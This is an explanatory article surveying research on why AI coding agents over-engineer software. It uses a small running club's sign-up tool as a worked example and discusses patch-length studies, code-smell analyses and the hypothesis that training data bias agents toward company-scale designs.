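# Why coding agents over-engineer, and how to fit their work to a user's real context

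## What over-engineering means, with a small club's sign-up tool as the example

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to carry out a request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A common complaint about such agents is that they build more than the job needs. A user asks for a small web page, for example, and gets several layers of code, a settings system and the sort of infrastructure a large company runs. Programmers call this over-engineering, meaning design or code that takes more effort than it is worth to the project. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, describes two of the company's own models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, as prone to adding extra files, needless abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic has since released newer models.

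### How a request becomes code

The model receives much more than the sentence or two the user types. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the rules on which folders it may write to, any standing guidance from the user, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the request itself. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, which may report finished work or ask the user a question.

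Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses a request to fix failing tests as its example. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. It also takes standing guidance from an instruction file, a text file in the project with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, which can lose early details. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in the instruction file.

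This loop does not supply the size of the project. In an empty folder, the agent has only its tools, the folder's name and the request. If the request does not include how many people will use the software, the agent has to ask the user or rely on what the model learned to expect in training.

### Forty runners and one server

Suppose a running club has 40 members, and one volunteer who looks after its website wants a tool for members to sign up for the week's runs. The tool will store names, phone numbers (so a run leader can ring someone who has not come back) and who is coming to each run. The club rents one cheap server.

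Suppose each member opens the tool five times a week, and each visit causes ten requests to the server, for the page, its images and the sign-up itself. Then:

40 members × 5 visits × 10 requests = 2,000 requests a week

On average, the server receives about 286 requests a day, or roughly one every five minutes. Even if all 40 members sign up within a minute of places opening for a popular run, it receives 400 requests in that minute, fewer than seven a second.

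A simple design can easily handle this load. One program serves the pages and records the sign-ups in a database file on the same server. SQLite, a free database, works this way and needs no separate database server. The SQLite project conservatively estimates that a website using it can safely handle 100,000 hits a day. That is about 350 times the club's load, or the traffic from 14,000 members with the same habits. SQLite allows only one write at a time, so simultaneous sign-ups queue, but each delays the others by a few dozen milliseconds at most. If all 40 runners signed up at the same instant, the last would wait a second or two.

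An over-engineered answer to the same request might contain the parts below. Each solves a real problem somewhere.

| Part | What it is for | What the club gets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate services for members, runs and notifications | Several teams can change and release their own part without waiting for each other | One volunteer with three programs to update |
| Message queue, which holds jobs until a worker program picks them up | Absorbs bursts that would swamp a server | Protection from a burst of seven requests a second |
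| Cache, a fast store of recent answers | Takes load off a busy database | A database that was idle anyway, and sometimes an out-of-date list |
| Role system with configurable permissions | Many kinds of staff need different access | A permissions screen for two kinds of user, organiser and member |
| Container orchestration, software that spreads programs over many machines and restarts them | Keeps a service running when a machine fails | The same single machine, with more software on it |

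Each added part also creates a need for others. Once the services run on several machines, a single database file is no longer suitable, because the SQLite project advises against having many computers open the same database directly over a network. The club then needs a client/server database, which has its own accounts and updates to manage. If the queue stops, sign-ups are held up without anyone noticing, so the system should have monitoring too.

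### What counts as too much

Whether software is over-engineered depends on the project's context: its users, load, data, budget, lifetime and maintainers, and the harm a failure would do. The code alone isn't enough to judge by. A message queue that is excessive for a small club's sign-up tool may well be the right choice for a marathon that sells 20,000 places in ten minutes.

People often use "over-engineering" for several related faults. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates them to explain why agents' code changes ran longer than the reference patch, the human-written change for the same task. It uses "overengineered" only for architectural overhead that the problem does not require, such as new classes, wrappers, settings or general-purpose machinery. Scope creep is work outside what the user asked for, whether or not it is complex.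 Wordy code does the same thing as the reference patch in more lines. Excess documentation and overly defensive code, which guards against cases the human programmer trusted not to occur, have their own categories. Suppose the volunteer asks the agent to correct the date format on the sign-up page. Building a plug-in system for date formats would be over-engineering, changing the page's colours as well would be scope creep, and writing fifteen lines where a built-in function would do would be wordy.

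Wang and colleagues had language models do the sorting and told them to treat the reference patch as the minimal, optimal answer. This can work for repairs to an established project, whose maintainers have already decided how much engineering it gets. The club's tool does not exist yet, so it has no reference patch and can only be judged against the project context.

The length of a change is also a poor guide to over-engineering. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer on a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, but tests and documentation made up about three quarters of the extra edits. To find surplus code, they removed each block in turn and reran the task's tests. On average, removing about 11% of an agent's blocks made no difference to the results. They treat this figure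 as an upper bound, since tests do not cover everything a project needs. For example, this method would count a nightly backup in the club's tool as surplus, because the sign-up tests would still pass without it.

Gold-plating means specifying or building features beyond what the customer needs. It is an older term from requirements engineering, the study of how software makers find out what people need. In Coding Horror's *Gold Plating*, the programmer Jeff Atwood quotes two kinds from Steve McConnell's book *Rapid Development*. Requirements gold-plating is in the specification from the start. McConnell's example is high performance, which projects demand more often than they need it. Developer gold-plating comes from programmers who want to try a new technology or copy a slick feature they saw elsewhere. Both can happen with a coding agent. The volunteer might ask for a tool that "scales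 to any number of users", or might ask only for a sign-up page and have the agent build one that scales. Atwood partly sympathizes with gold-platers, because he thinks careless software is far more common than over-polished software.

Over-engineering can also happen when the user approves the work. In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), Jochen Lillich describes a side project, an interactive website connected to the streaming service Twitch. The agent proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient, and Lillich approved it without understanding it. The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent review found it too flawed to salvage. The second attempt, done in smaller pieces, produced a lot of code that appeared to work, including code to recover when Twitch issues an access token and the website fails to store it. Lillich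 asked only then whether the code was useful enough day to day to justify the upkeep, and the model's answer was no. The problem was, in Lillich's words, "a castle where I needed a house". It was not scope creep, because Lillich had approved the work.

When asked where it had gone wrong, the model replied that its distributed-systems vocabulary had led it to add needless protection, and that it had known the site was not safety-critical but had not limited the design accordingly. A model's explanation of its own behaviour after the fact is weak evidence about the cause, though the day was certainly wasted.

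### "You aren't gonna need it"

The best-known rule against building too much is "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI. It comes from extreme programming, a late-1990s method in which teams release software in short cycles, test it automatically and keep reworking the code as requirements change. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, traces the phrase to a conversation between Kent Beck and Chet Hendrickson on C3, a payroll project at the car maker Chrysler. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck recalls that Hendrickson had a simple solution that would be insufficient in three weeks, so he wanted to build the complicated one straight away. Beck said, "You aren't going to need it." Hendrickson offered an example and then protested, but Beck gave the same answer each time, until Hendrickson said "Oh" and walked off.

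Beck, Ron Jeffries and others worked out the rule in public on an early wiki. According to C2 Wiki's *You Arent Gonna Need It*, programmers should leave a feature until they need it, even if they are totally sure that they will, because usually the need never comes or turns out quite different from what they foresaw. By this rule, the club's tool should not include a payment module just because the club might some day charge for races.

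Fowler applies YAGNI only to complexity that a team adds now for a later feature. It doesn't rule out work that keeps code easy to change, since waiting is safe only if the team can add the feature later without pain. It also allows small preparations that add no real complexity, such as keeping error messages in one table in case someone wants to translate them. Beck treats YAGNI as a question of timing: "Building structure too soon is as risky as building structure too late." On the wiki, Beck also denied that it means forgetting experience. A programmer writing a leap-year function who knows the awkward years from past trouble should write tests for them, and has not finished until those tests pass.

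Jeffries mentioned on the same page that the C3 engineers routinely deleted any method that no other code called. A reader, Andrew Cates, asked whether they also stopped making backups when they hadn't had a crash for a while.

### More than the minimum

The volunteer needs a backup now, even though it will be useless until the disk fails. The tool also needs a login, because it holds 40 people's phone numbers and a stranger who finds the list can misuse it. Light traffic means the tool needs little capacity, but how much protection it needs depends on the data it holds. It would be wrong to leave out the login and backups, even though the tool would take less work to build.

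Both can stay small. A well-tested library can handle the login, with a single yes-or-no field to mark organisers instead of the over-engineered version's role system. A nightly job can use SQLite's own backup function to make a single-file copy and store it off the server. Requirements engineers call demands like these non-functional requirements, because they concern how well software works (its speed, security and reliability) rather than what it does. A one-line request for a sign-up page mentions none of them, so an agent that follows it literally will leave them out.

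Anthropic's sample instruction against over-engineering includes the sentence "The right amount of complexity is the minimum needed for the current task." That is hard to disagree with, but following it depends entirely on what counts as "needed".

### Where the views part

Most people would agree that a sign-up tool for 40 runners doesn't need a message queue, but they disagree about why an agent would propose one. One explanation is that models learned from code and advice written largely for companies, so they default to designs that suit a company. Another is that human or model ratings used later in training may favour answers that look more thorough. A third is that the request leaves too much out and the agent fills the gaps, much as human developers do when they add features nobody requested. The remedy depends on the cause, since better requests would solve the third problem but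 might do little about the second.

The harm from over-engineering is less certain than the complaints suggest. An agent writes extra code in seconds, so the objection that it wastes a programmer's time is much weaker, and some of that code may be the login or backup that the user forgot to mention. Beck thinks faster coding changes little, because YAGNI was never meant to save the effort of writing code. Beck's argument appears in a text that a model wrote for future models, after a conversation in which a model turned out not to understand the rule. Goel and colleagues leave open whether human reviewers would want the extra code removed.

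The obvious remedy is for the volunteer to tell the agent the club's scale ("40 members, one server") or ask for something simple. Anthropic assumes this works in its sample instruction, but recommending a wording doesn't measure its effect. In Lillich's case, the model already had the relevant fact, according to its own output.

If the user has not given the scale, the agent may be able to infer it from the volunteer's folder, which might contain a membership list with 40 rows or the invoice for the server. Asking a clarifying question, one that settles a missing or ambiguous requirement, is more direct, and the agent loop allows it. But questions take up the volunteer's time, and the volunteer must be able to answer them. A volunteer can easily say how many people are in the club, but one who has never heard of a message queue can't say whether the club needs one.

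## How much unrequested code agents write

One developer's wasted day shows that agents sometimes build too much, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need a standard for the right amount of code. Many take it from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests and a reference patch by the project's developers. If an agent solves a problem with far more code than the reference patch, some of that code may be unnecessary.

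### Longer than the human fix

Wang and colleagues compared human-written reference patches with patches that solved the same tasks, written by models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. All the models used the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent, so differences in patch length between models do not come from the harness. From both the agent's patch and the reference patch, Wang and colleagues deleted new files (such as a script that reproduces the bug), non-Python files (mostly documentation) and changes to tests. They then divided the remaining length of the agent's patch, in characters, by that of the reference patch.

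Suppose the reference patch for some bug has 400 characters after this cleaning. The agent's patch has 1,940: 800 in a new script that reproduces the bug, 450 in tests, 50 in a changelog and 640 in the project's existing Python files. Only the 640 count:

640 ÷ 400 = 1.6

Without the cleaning, the ratio would be 4.85 (1,940 ÷ 400), mostly because of a script the maintainers can delete and tests they may want to keep.

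Wang and colleagues calculated each model's average ratio and the share of its solved patches with a ratio above 1.5. The share is useful because a few huge patches can distort an average. For example, if nine patches have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 11, the average is 2, even though only one of the ten is longer than its reference.

For every model, more than 15% of solved patches exceeded the 1.5 threshold. Both this share and the average tended to be higher for more recently released models. The average was only weakly related to how many tasks a model solved.

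The gap looks larger when the count includes tests and scripts. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) measured 28 repair systems from the November 2025 leaderboard. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers did. Four systems changed over 1,000% more, and most of their successful patches contained edits to tests or reproduction scripts. Such edits don't explain the whole gap, because the median system's patches also raised cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, by 44% more than the developers' patches.

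Unlike Wang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that the more successful systems wrote longer patches. The disagreement may be due to the harnesses, since the 28 systems used many different ones. Systems that revised a patch repeatedly changed 406% more lines than the developers did, while the rest changed 96% more.

### What the extra code consists of

For each agent patch that was longer than its reference patch, Wang and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to identify why. Each model received the problem and both patches, and chose one or more causes from a list of five.

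| Cause | Share of longer patches | Examples from the judges' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy implementation | About 60% | A loop where a built-in function would do |
| Scope creep | 50–65% | Unrequested features, reformatted lines, reordered imports |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% | Extra error handling, checks for missing values |
| Excess documentation | 20–30% | Comments that explain obvious code |
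| Over-engineering | About 10% | New classes, wrappers or settings that the fix does not need |

The shares add up to well over 100% because many patches had more than one cause.

The judges saw added architecture in only about one in ten of the longer patches, so most of the excess length in bug fixes probably comes from something simpler. But these shares count patches, not characters. A reordered import and a whole unrequested feature each count once as scope creep, and a few patches with elaborate architecture could still contain a lot of the extra text. If the volunteer asks an agent to correct the date format on the sign-up page, these figures suggest that the agent is much more likely to write wordy code or make a few unrelated edits than to build a plug-in system.

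### How far to trust the reference patch

The 10% figure may be too low, because Wang and colleagues deleted new files from the patches before measuring them. A programmer who adds a plug-in system usually puts it in a new file. A patch with a two-line fix and a new 300-line module could therefore have a ratio of 1 and never reach the judges. The undercount may be small, though, since an agent has less reason to add a module when it repairs a bug than when it builds something new.

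The comparison also assumes that the developers wrote the right amount of code, so if the agent adds a useful check that they forgot, the addition counts against it. An edit to any function that the reference patch does not change could count as scope creep, even if the agent just fixed the bug in a different place.

The same judges also compared the behaviour of each solved patch with that of its reference. Both judges found at least one difference in 57% of the patches, and in more than half for every model. About 20% of patches lacked some behaviour of the reference, and more than 10% made a functional change unrelated to the problem. Many agent patches are therefore different solutions rather than longer versions of the reference. Wang and colleagues point out that a difference is not always a mistake, because the problem descriptions leave some choices open.

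The judges mostly agreed on whether a patch behaved differently (one flagged 66% of patches, the other 62%). They agreed less on the kind of difference, which is a reason to treat the shares by cause as rough, too.

Goel and colleagues removed each block from the models' patches and reran the tests, and they did the same with the developers' own patches. They tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 1.09 times as many excluding test files. Counting only program code, the ratio was 0.86. On the typical task, the models and developers changed equal amounts of program code. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if a minority of patches account for most of the excess.

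Whether agents leave more unneeded code than people depends on how "needed" is defined. The table shows the average share of a patch's code blocks that are needed under three definitions.

| A block is needed if removing it… | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or takes away behaviour that the developers' patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
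| makes a test fail or changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents do slightly better than developers if blocks of code are judged by the tests alone. They do worse if a block can also count as needed by matching the developers' patch, but that rule favours the developers because their blocks always match their own patch. Agents are slightly ahead again if any effect on behaviour is enough. So there is no clear sign that agents write much more unneeded program code than people do when fixing bugs.

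Reviewers can't skip the surplus code that remains, because it is rarely harmless. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the agent blocks that the tests did not need still changed what the program does, for example by raising or hiding an error on similar inputs. In 45% of cases, removing the block made the program behave like the developers' version, so the agent had changed something the developers had left as it was.

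The agents added 83% of the 3,987 surplus blocks while writing the fix and only 154 (4%) while exploring the code or reproducing the bug, so little of the surplus was left over from debugging. The amount also varied a lot between models of similar ability. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Claude left 0.34 surplus blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches. According to Goel and colleagues, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They could reject a patch because it didn't work, broke other code or was of poor quality, so this figure doesn't measure how much unrequested code agents write.

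### From repairs to new features

An agent fixing a bug in an established project has few decisions to make about architecture. Many of the benchmark's problems come from Django, a web framework whose maintainers chose the settings system and folder structure long ago, and a fix has to fit in with them. An agent that starts on the club's tool in an empty folder makes all these choices itself. The number of users should shape the whole design of a new tool, but it hardly matters to a bug in date handling. Results from bug fixes are therefore a poor guide to how agents behave on projects where stated scale matters most.

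Goel and colleagues used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. The tasks ask for new features, which makes them somewhat closer to work on new projects, and the patches have about six times as many blocks as those on SWE-bench Verified. Program code made up 58% of the extra edits (test changes plus anything not needed to pass the tests), compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of the agents' code blocks were not needed to pass the tests, and neither were about 21% of the developers'. Models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more surplus code.

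In larger tasks, more of the excess is program code, but the developers' patches contain as much of it as the agents' patches do. Some of this code may well be useful, because a large feature has more behaviour that the tests might not cover.

### Whole applications

In two studies, agents built complete applications, and automatic checkers then scanned them for code smells, which are signs of poor design in code that may still work correctly.

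In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) first studied small programs. Five models each attempted 90 programming-contest problems, and the researchers checked all the code, whether or not it worked, and compared it with one human solution to each problem. The clearest difference was in overlong functions. The checker found 11 in the code of Qwen3-Coder 480B, 5 in that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 1 in the human solutions. The human programmers had a different fault, storing a value for a whole class when only some of its functions used it. Zhu and colleagues think that larger models write long functions because they try to handle every edge case. A more detailed prompt did not help, and the count for Qwen3-Coder rose to 13. But this was not a fair test of adding detail, because the prompt also told the models to put the core logic inside a single function.

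To study whole applications, Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, which gives several agents roles in a software company, such as architect, engineer and tester. It built five applications, including a road-crossing game, a personal finance tracker and an online bookstore. Each had four versions with a growing list of requested features, making 20 projects in total.

The main faults changed with the kind of software, from long functions to functions with too many branches, classes that did too much, the same outside calls written out repeatedly, related behaviour scattered over several files, and parts that depended on less stable parts. The number of architectural smells differed between the five applications and rose almost in step with the number of lines (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). The length of the feature list made no measurable difference, although with only five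 projects at each stage the researchers could easily have missed one.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents get worse at managing a program's design as they write more code. Their figures don't establish this, because they are total counts of code smells rather than smells per line. A program twice as long will have about twice as many smells if the code quality stays the same.

The projects also aren't evidence that agents add unrequested architecture, because Zhu and colleagues told the agents to use separate modules and an object-oriented design. They did so because the agents in early trials often put everything into one script or one enormous class. One script might have been about right for the club's sign-up tool.

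In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026), one researcher guided Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through building ten larger projects feature by feature, without writing any code by hand. The projects included an online shop, a social network app and a point-of-sale system. On average, they had 16,965 lines in 114 files and met 91% of their requirements.

A commercial checker, CodeScene, found 1,305 design problems in the ten projects. Four kinds made up about four fifths of them:

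| Problem | Count | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | 383 | Move the shared part into one function |
| Methods with too many paths | 377 | Split the method into smaller ones |
| Overlong methods | 171 | Split the method into smaller ones |
| Complicated conditions | 112 | Give the condition a function and a name of its own |

Fixing most of these quality faults would mean adding structure. In a vocabulary app, for example, Cursor wrote separate methods for easy, medium and hard quizzes. Together with their helper methods, they contain about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones. The code is longer than it needs to be because it has too little abstraction, whereas people who complain of over-engineering usually mean too much. The complexity of the methods does fit with an earlier study of GitHub projects, which found that code complexity rose after the projects adopted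 Cursor.

A second checker, SonarQube, gave similar results. It produced 4,805 warnings, but the researchers threw out a third as false alarms. One rule, for example, flagged underscores in class names, which WordPress recommends for its plug-ins. Of the 3,193 remaining warnings, 1,128 were about code that departed from a framework's recommended practice. In 540 cases, part of a web page did not declare what data it expected, which would take more code to fix. The 397 warnings about dead, duplicate or redundant code come closer to counting excess code, but they include small things such as unused imports and repeated error messages.

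The size of the projects isn't evidence of excess, because Kashif and colleagues accepted only projects with at least 8,000 lines of code, three technologies and several architectural components. Cursor also drafted the detailed requirements from a shorter description, and a researcher then corrected them. If Cursor added unnecessary features to that list, the researchers would have counted them as requirements and given credit for each one that worked. Sixteen requirements remained incomplete, 11 of them because Cursor had left something out.

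A pilot for the same study is more relevant to what agents build when nobody asks for something big. Kashif and colleagues gave Cursor short, simple project descriptions, and the resulting programs had fewer than 1,000 lines. CodeScene found no significant problems in them. To get larger software that worked, the researchers had to write much more detailed descriptions and guide Cursor step by step. This is some evidence against the idea that agents build company-scale software whatever the request. The evidence is weak because 1,000 lines can be far too many for a simple program, and the researchers did not check how many lines the programs needed.

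## The view that training data make agents assume a company's project

In the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents and code. One explanation of over-engineering is that most of what people publish about building software is written by professionals for other professionals, so the model learns that software typically looks like a company's software. On this view, when a volunteer asks for a club's sign-up tool, the result resembles the sign-up tools that were most common in the training text.

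This view would explain why agents add message queues, caches and role systems, which are standard topics of professional advice. Models from rival developers should also share the habit, because they learn from much the same public text. The habit could arise without any mistake by the user or in later training.

### Guessing whose project it is

A request for a sign-up tool could come from a running club, a chain of gyms or a firm that sells event software. A model that predicts text well gives each possibility its due weight:

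p(code | request) = Σ p(context | request) × p(code | request, context)

The left side is the probability that a particular piece of code follows the request. The sum (Σ) runs over all the project contexts the request might come from. For each context, the formula multiplies the probability of that context, given the request, by the probability of the code in that context. If most of the matching examples are company products, they dominate the sum.

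The result usually resembles either a company's design or a hobbyist's, rather than a mix of the two, because a model writes code piece by piece and each piece becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Once it has created a folder for a notifications service, the most likely continuation is a system with several more services.

The formula also gives the effect of a detail in the request. Suppose that 70% of requests for a sign-up tool are for company products and 30% for personal tools. This is the training prior, what the model expects before it takes account of the details. Suppose too that the words "for my running club" appear in 1% of the company requests and 20% of the personal ones. (All these numbers are made up.)

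| | Company product | Personal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests | 70% | 30% |
| Share of these with "for my running club" | 1% | 20% |
| Requests of this kind with the phrase, out of all requests | 0.7% | 6% |

Among requests with the phrase, the share for company products is:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 6) ≈ 10%

So four words should cut the chance that a request is for a company product from 70% to about 10%. Because the phrase is 20 times as common in personal requests, a company product would remain the better guess only if more than 95% of all requests were for company products.

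A skewed prior can therefore explain why an agent adds a message queue when the user has said nothing about the project. If the user has mentioned the running club and the agent still builds for a company, it is failing to use that evidence, which a skewed prior alone doesn't explain.

This could go wrong in two places in the formula. First, the model may not have learned what the phrase implies about the context. Public repositories contain finished programs but rarely the requests that led to them, so the training text may contain few examples of a club's request followed by the club's code.

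Alternatively, the model may get the context right but have a wrong idea of what software for a small club looks like. Programmers often demonstrate large-scale techniques on small, familiar businesses. *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues, 2026) used PetClinic, a public example program for a veterinary clinic, as one of two systems in an experiment. The paper's reference version of PetClinic has seven separate services, including one for administration and one for configuration. A real vet's practice could probably manage with one program. A model that learned from many such examples might propose seven services for the running club too. Stating the club's size in the request would correct a wrong guess about the context, but not a wrong idea of what software suits a club that size.

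### Popular languages and libraries

The clearest evidence that models fall back on common choices comes from how they choose programming languages and libraries (packages of ready-made code). *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight are now well out of date.

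The models first wrote code for 525 Python tasks that did not name the libraries to use. They used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The prompt told them to use an external library, but other wordings gave similar results.

Twist and colleagues then asked eight models for the initial code of five new projects for which Python is a poor choice because they need high performance, such as a trading platform with very short delays. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs. No model ever used Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe programs.

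The models also ranked the best languages for the same projects. Their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A model could give sensible advice about a project and then write code that ignored it. For training data to explain the running-club example, the model must fail in the same way, by having the relevant knowledge but not using it when it writes the code.

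However, the direction of the bias fits this view poorly. A trading platform is clearly corporate software, yet seven of the eight models mostly wrote it in Python, a language better known for quick development than for speed. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, a minimal framework (a ready-made skeleton for an application). These models defaulted to what was popular, whether or not it suited a company. The same habit would produce over-engineering only where elaborate designs are popular.

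A more recent survey of a real coding agent gives mixed evidence for this view. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts, such as "how do i deploy this?", in four small starter projects. When it made a clear choice of database, it chose PostgreSQL, which needs a separate database server, in 73 of 125 cases and SQLite in 20. But it never made a traditional cloud provider such as Amazon its first choice for hosting an application. For feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, it usually built its own simple system from settings files and similar parts instead of adding a commercial service. These choices are more typical of a start-up than of a large corporation. PostgreSQL may also have been reasonable, since one of the starter projects was a commercial web application. Ong and Vikati note that they can't tell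 whether Claude Code picks a tool because it is better or because it is more common in the training data.

The starter project affected Claude Code's answers more than the wording of the prompt did, so existing code can evidently shift a default. For deployment, Claude Code chose the hosting company Vercel in every JavaScript web project, but Railway in 82% of answers for the Python project.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found something similar in 26,760 code changes that five agents proposed to established public projects. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries, while each model in the earlier Python tasks used fewer than 40. Twist and Zhang suggest that the surrounding project encourages a wider choice. The comparison is loose, because 1,832 projects in four languages need more libraries than a few hundred Python exercises.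 The agents also added new libraries to a project's list of dependencies in only 1.3% of the changes, so they were mostly following choices people had already made.

### Microservices on request

The separate services in the over-engineered sign-up tool are microservices, a typical company design. Three studies from 2026 examined microservices that models had designed or written. The researchers asked for microservices in all three, so the results can show only what models add when told to use microservices, not whether they would choose them unprompted.

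Albuquerque and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model at least ten requirements for each of two systems, PetClinic and an online bookstore. They asked it for microservices and the links between them, then compared its answers with existing public versions. Across both systems, o3 proposed three services that the reference versions did not have and left out three that they did. The reference versions had 38 links, while o3 proposed 66, of which 34 had no counterpart. For PetClinic, it drew 48 one-way links between eight services, out of a possible 56. Six experienced software architects, who rated the designs without knowing where they came from, gave these an average of 2 out of 5 for plausibility, and one complained of "connecting everything with everything".

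Albuquerque and colleagues describe the extra services, which handled tasks such as auditing, configuration and notifications, as "overextensions of learned microservice design priors". This fits the view well, but it is an interpretation, as they did not examine any training data. When the prompt included just one example design for a different system, the surplus links fell from 34 to 14 and the surplus services from three to one. Since o3 produced only one design per system and prompt, some of the difference may be due to chance.

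An example doesn't always lead to a smaller design. In *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to split two existing applications into microservices. Both developers' models proposed 7.5 services on average without an example and 11 or more with one, though with far fewer links between the services. The match between the two developers' models would be expected if they had learned from similar text, but they also worked from the same descriptions, which already divided each application into components. Pereira and colleagues make no claim about which designs were better.

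The third study, *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (Adnan, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), examined finished code. Claude Code, Codex and Code Qwen wrote 144 replacements for individual services removed from four existing systems. The prompts asked for a complete microservice and gave the agent the role of a senior engineer with over 12 years' experience in distributed systems, which should bring out a company style if any prompt could. Yet the code from Claude Code and Codex was about as long as the human originals and 20–30% less complex, as measured by the number of paths through it and how hard it is to follow.

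This is weaker evidence than it may appear against the idea that agents overcomplicate everything they write. The decision to use microservices had already been made, and even a needless service can contain very simple code. Simple code can also lack error handling that the service needs.

There is evidence that agents also build too little. *Context Before Code* (2026), a report on developing two systems with AI, found that vague prompts tended to produce code with minimal functionality. The code usually lacked role checks, rules to keep different users' data apart and background processing unless the developers specified them. The small programs in the pilot by Kashif and colleagues and the single scripts in the early trials by Zhu and colleagues are further evidence. If training data always led agents to assume a company's project, vague prompts should have produced the most company-like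 software.

A looser version of the view can accommodate this. Small clues in a request may suggest a company without the user intending it. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture Without Architects* that agents make architectural decisions in seconds, that almost nobody reviews these choices as architecture, and that the prompt's wording helps determine the infrastructure. In their case study, changing only the prompt produced systems with different structures for the same task. A volunteer who asks for a "platform" with "user management" may well get something larger than one who asks for a sign-up page.

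### What is in the training text

One objection is that most public code isn't corporate. Anyone can publish a repository, and many contain coursework, experiments or abandoned side projects. Companies keep most of their products' code private. A model trained on public repositories should, if anything, produce code suited to a small personal project.

One reply is that a model learns from text, so large repositories count for more than small ones. Imagine a collection of 100 repositories. Ninety-nine are personal projects with 500 lines each, and one is a professional system with 200,000 lines:

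99 × 500 = 49,500 lines of personal code

200,000 ÷ (200,000 + 49,500) ≈ 80%

So 99% of the repositories are personal, but 80% of the code is professional.

Filtering may skew the training data further toward company projects. If a model's developer keeps only code that is popular, well documented and thoroughly tested, a volunteer's sign-up script will probably be left out. Models also learn from manuals, tutorials and articles on good practice. These tend to explain how to handle growth, large teams and failing machines, and people rarely write about a club website that has run for years on one cheap server without trouble.

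However, much of the large-scale public code belongs to frameworks and libraries, which aren't company products either. They need settings, extension points and general-purpose machinery because thousands of unknown programmers will use them in different ways. A model that imitated them would write the club's tool as though strangers were going to build on it. It would over-engineer the tool by copying the habits of library authors, not those of large companies.

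All these replies are plausible, but figures that could settle the matter are scarce. According to Twist and colleagues, model developers typically do not disclose the exact code they use for training, although there is strong evidence that they rely heavily on GitHub, the largest host of public repositories. Even with a full list of repositories, someone would still have to work out how many users, maintainers and servers each project had.

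Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, but the models in the study used it for 90–97% of general programming tasks. Twist and colleagues argue that an even sample of GitHub would have produced a more balanced mix of languages. They conclude that model developers probably favour Python when they select training text or encourage it in post-training, the later stage that uses examples, ratings and tests. If so, the contents of GitHub are a poor guide to a model's defaults, and the objection is weaker. But this explanation also weakens the case against the training text, because post-training alone could have produced the bias.

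Some evidence also suggests that well-known repositories influence agents more than obscure ones. In one part of Adnan and colleagues' experiment, the agent could read the rest of each system. With the shorter of two prompts, Claude Code's replacement services passed over 90% of the tests in both popular public projects, but only 67% and 44% in two private student projects. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned the public projects in training. In another part, the agents worked from the requirements alone and faced different tests. The gap almost disappeared for Claude Code, so the student projects' tests in the first part may just have been harder to match.

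Agents are now changing the mix of projects in training data, whatever it was originally. They write a growing share of public code, and later models learn from that code. If agents over-engineer small projects now, future training data will contain more small projects with unnecessary components such as message queues.

### Good form, broken software

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) found that models were better at simpler designs, though one might expect them to be good at writing company-style code if their training text is full of it.

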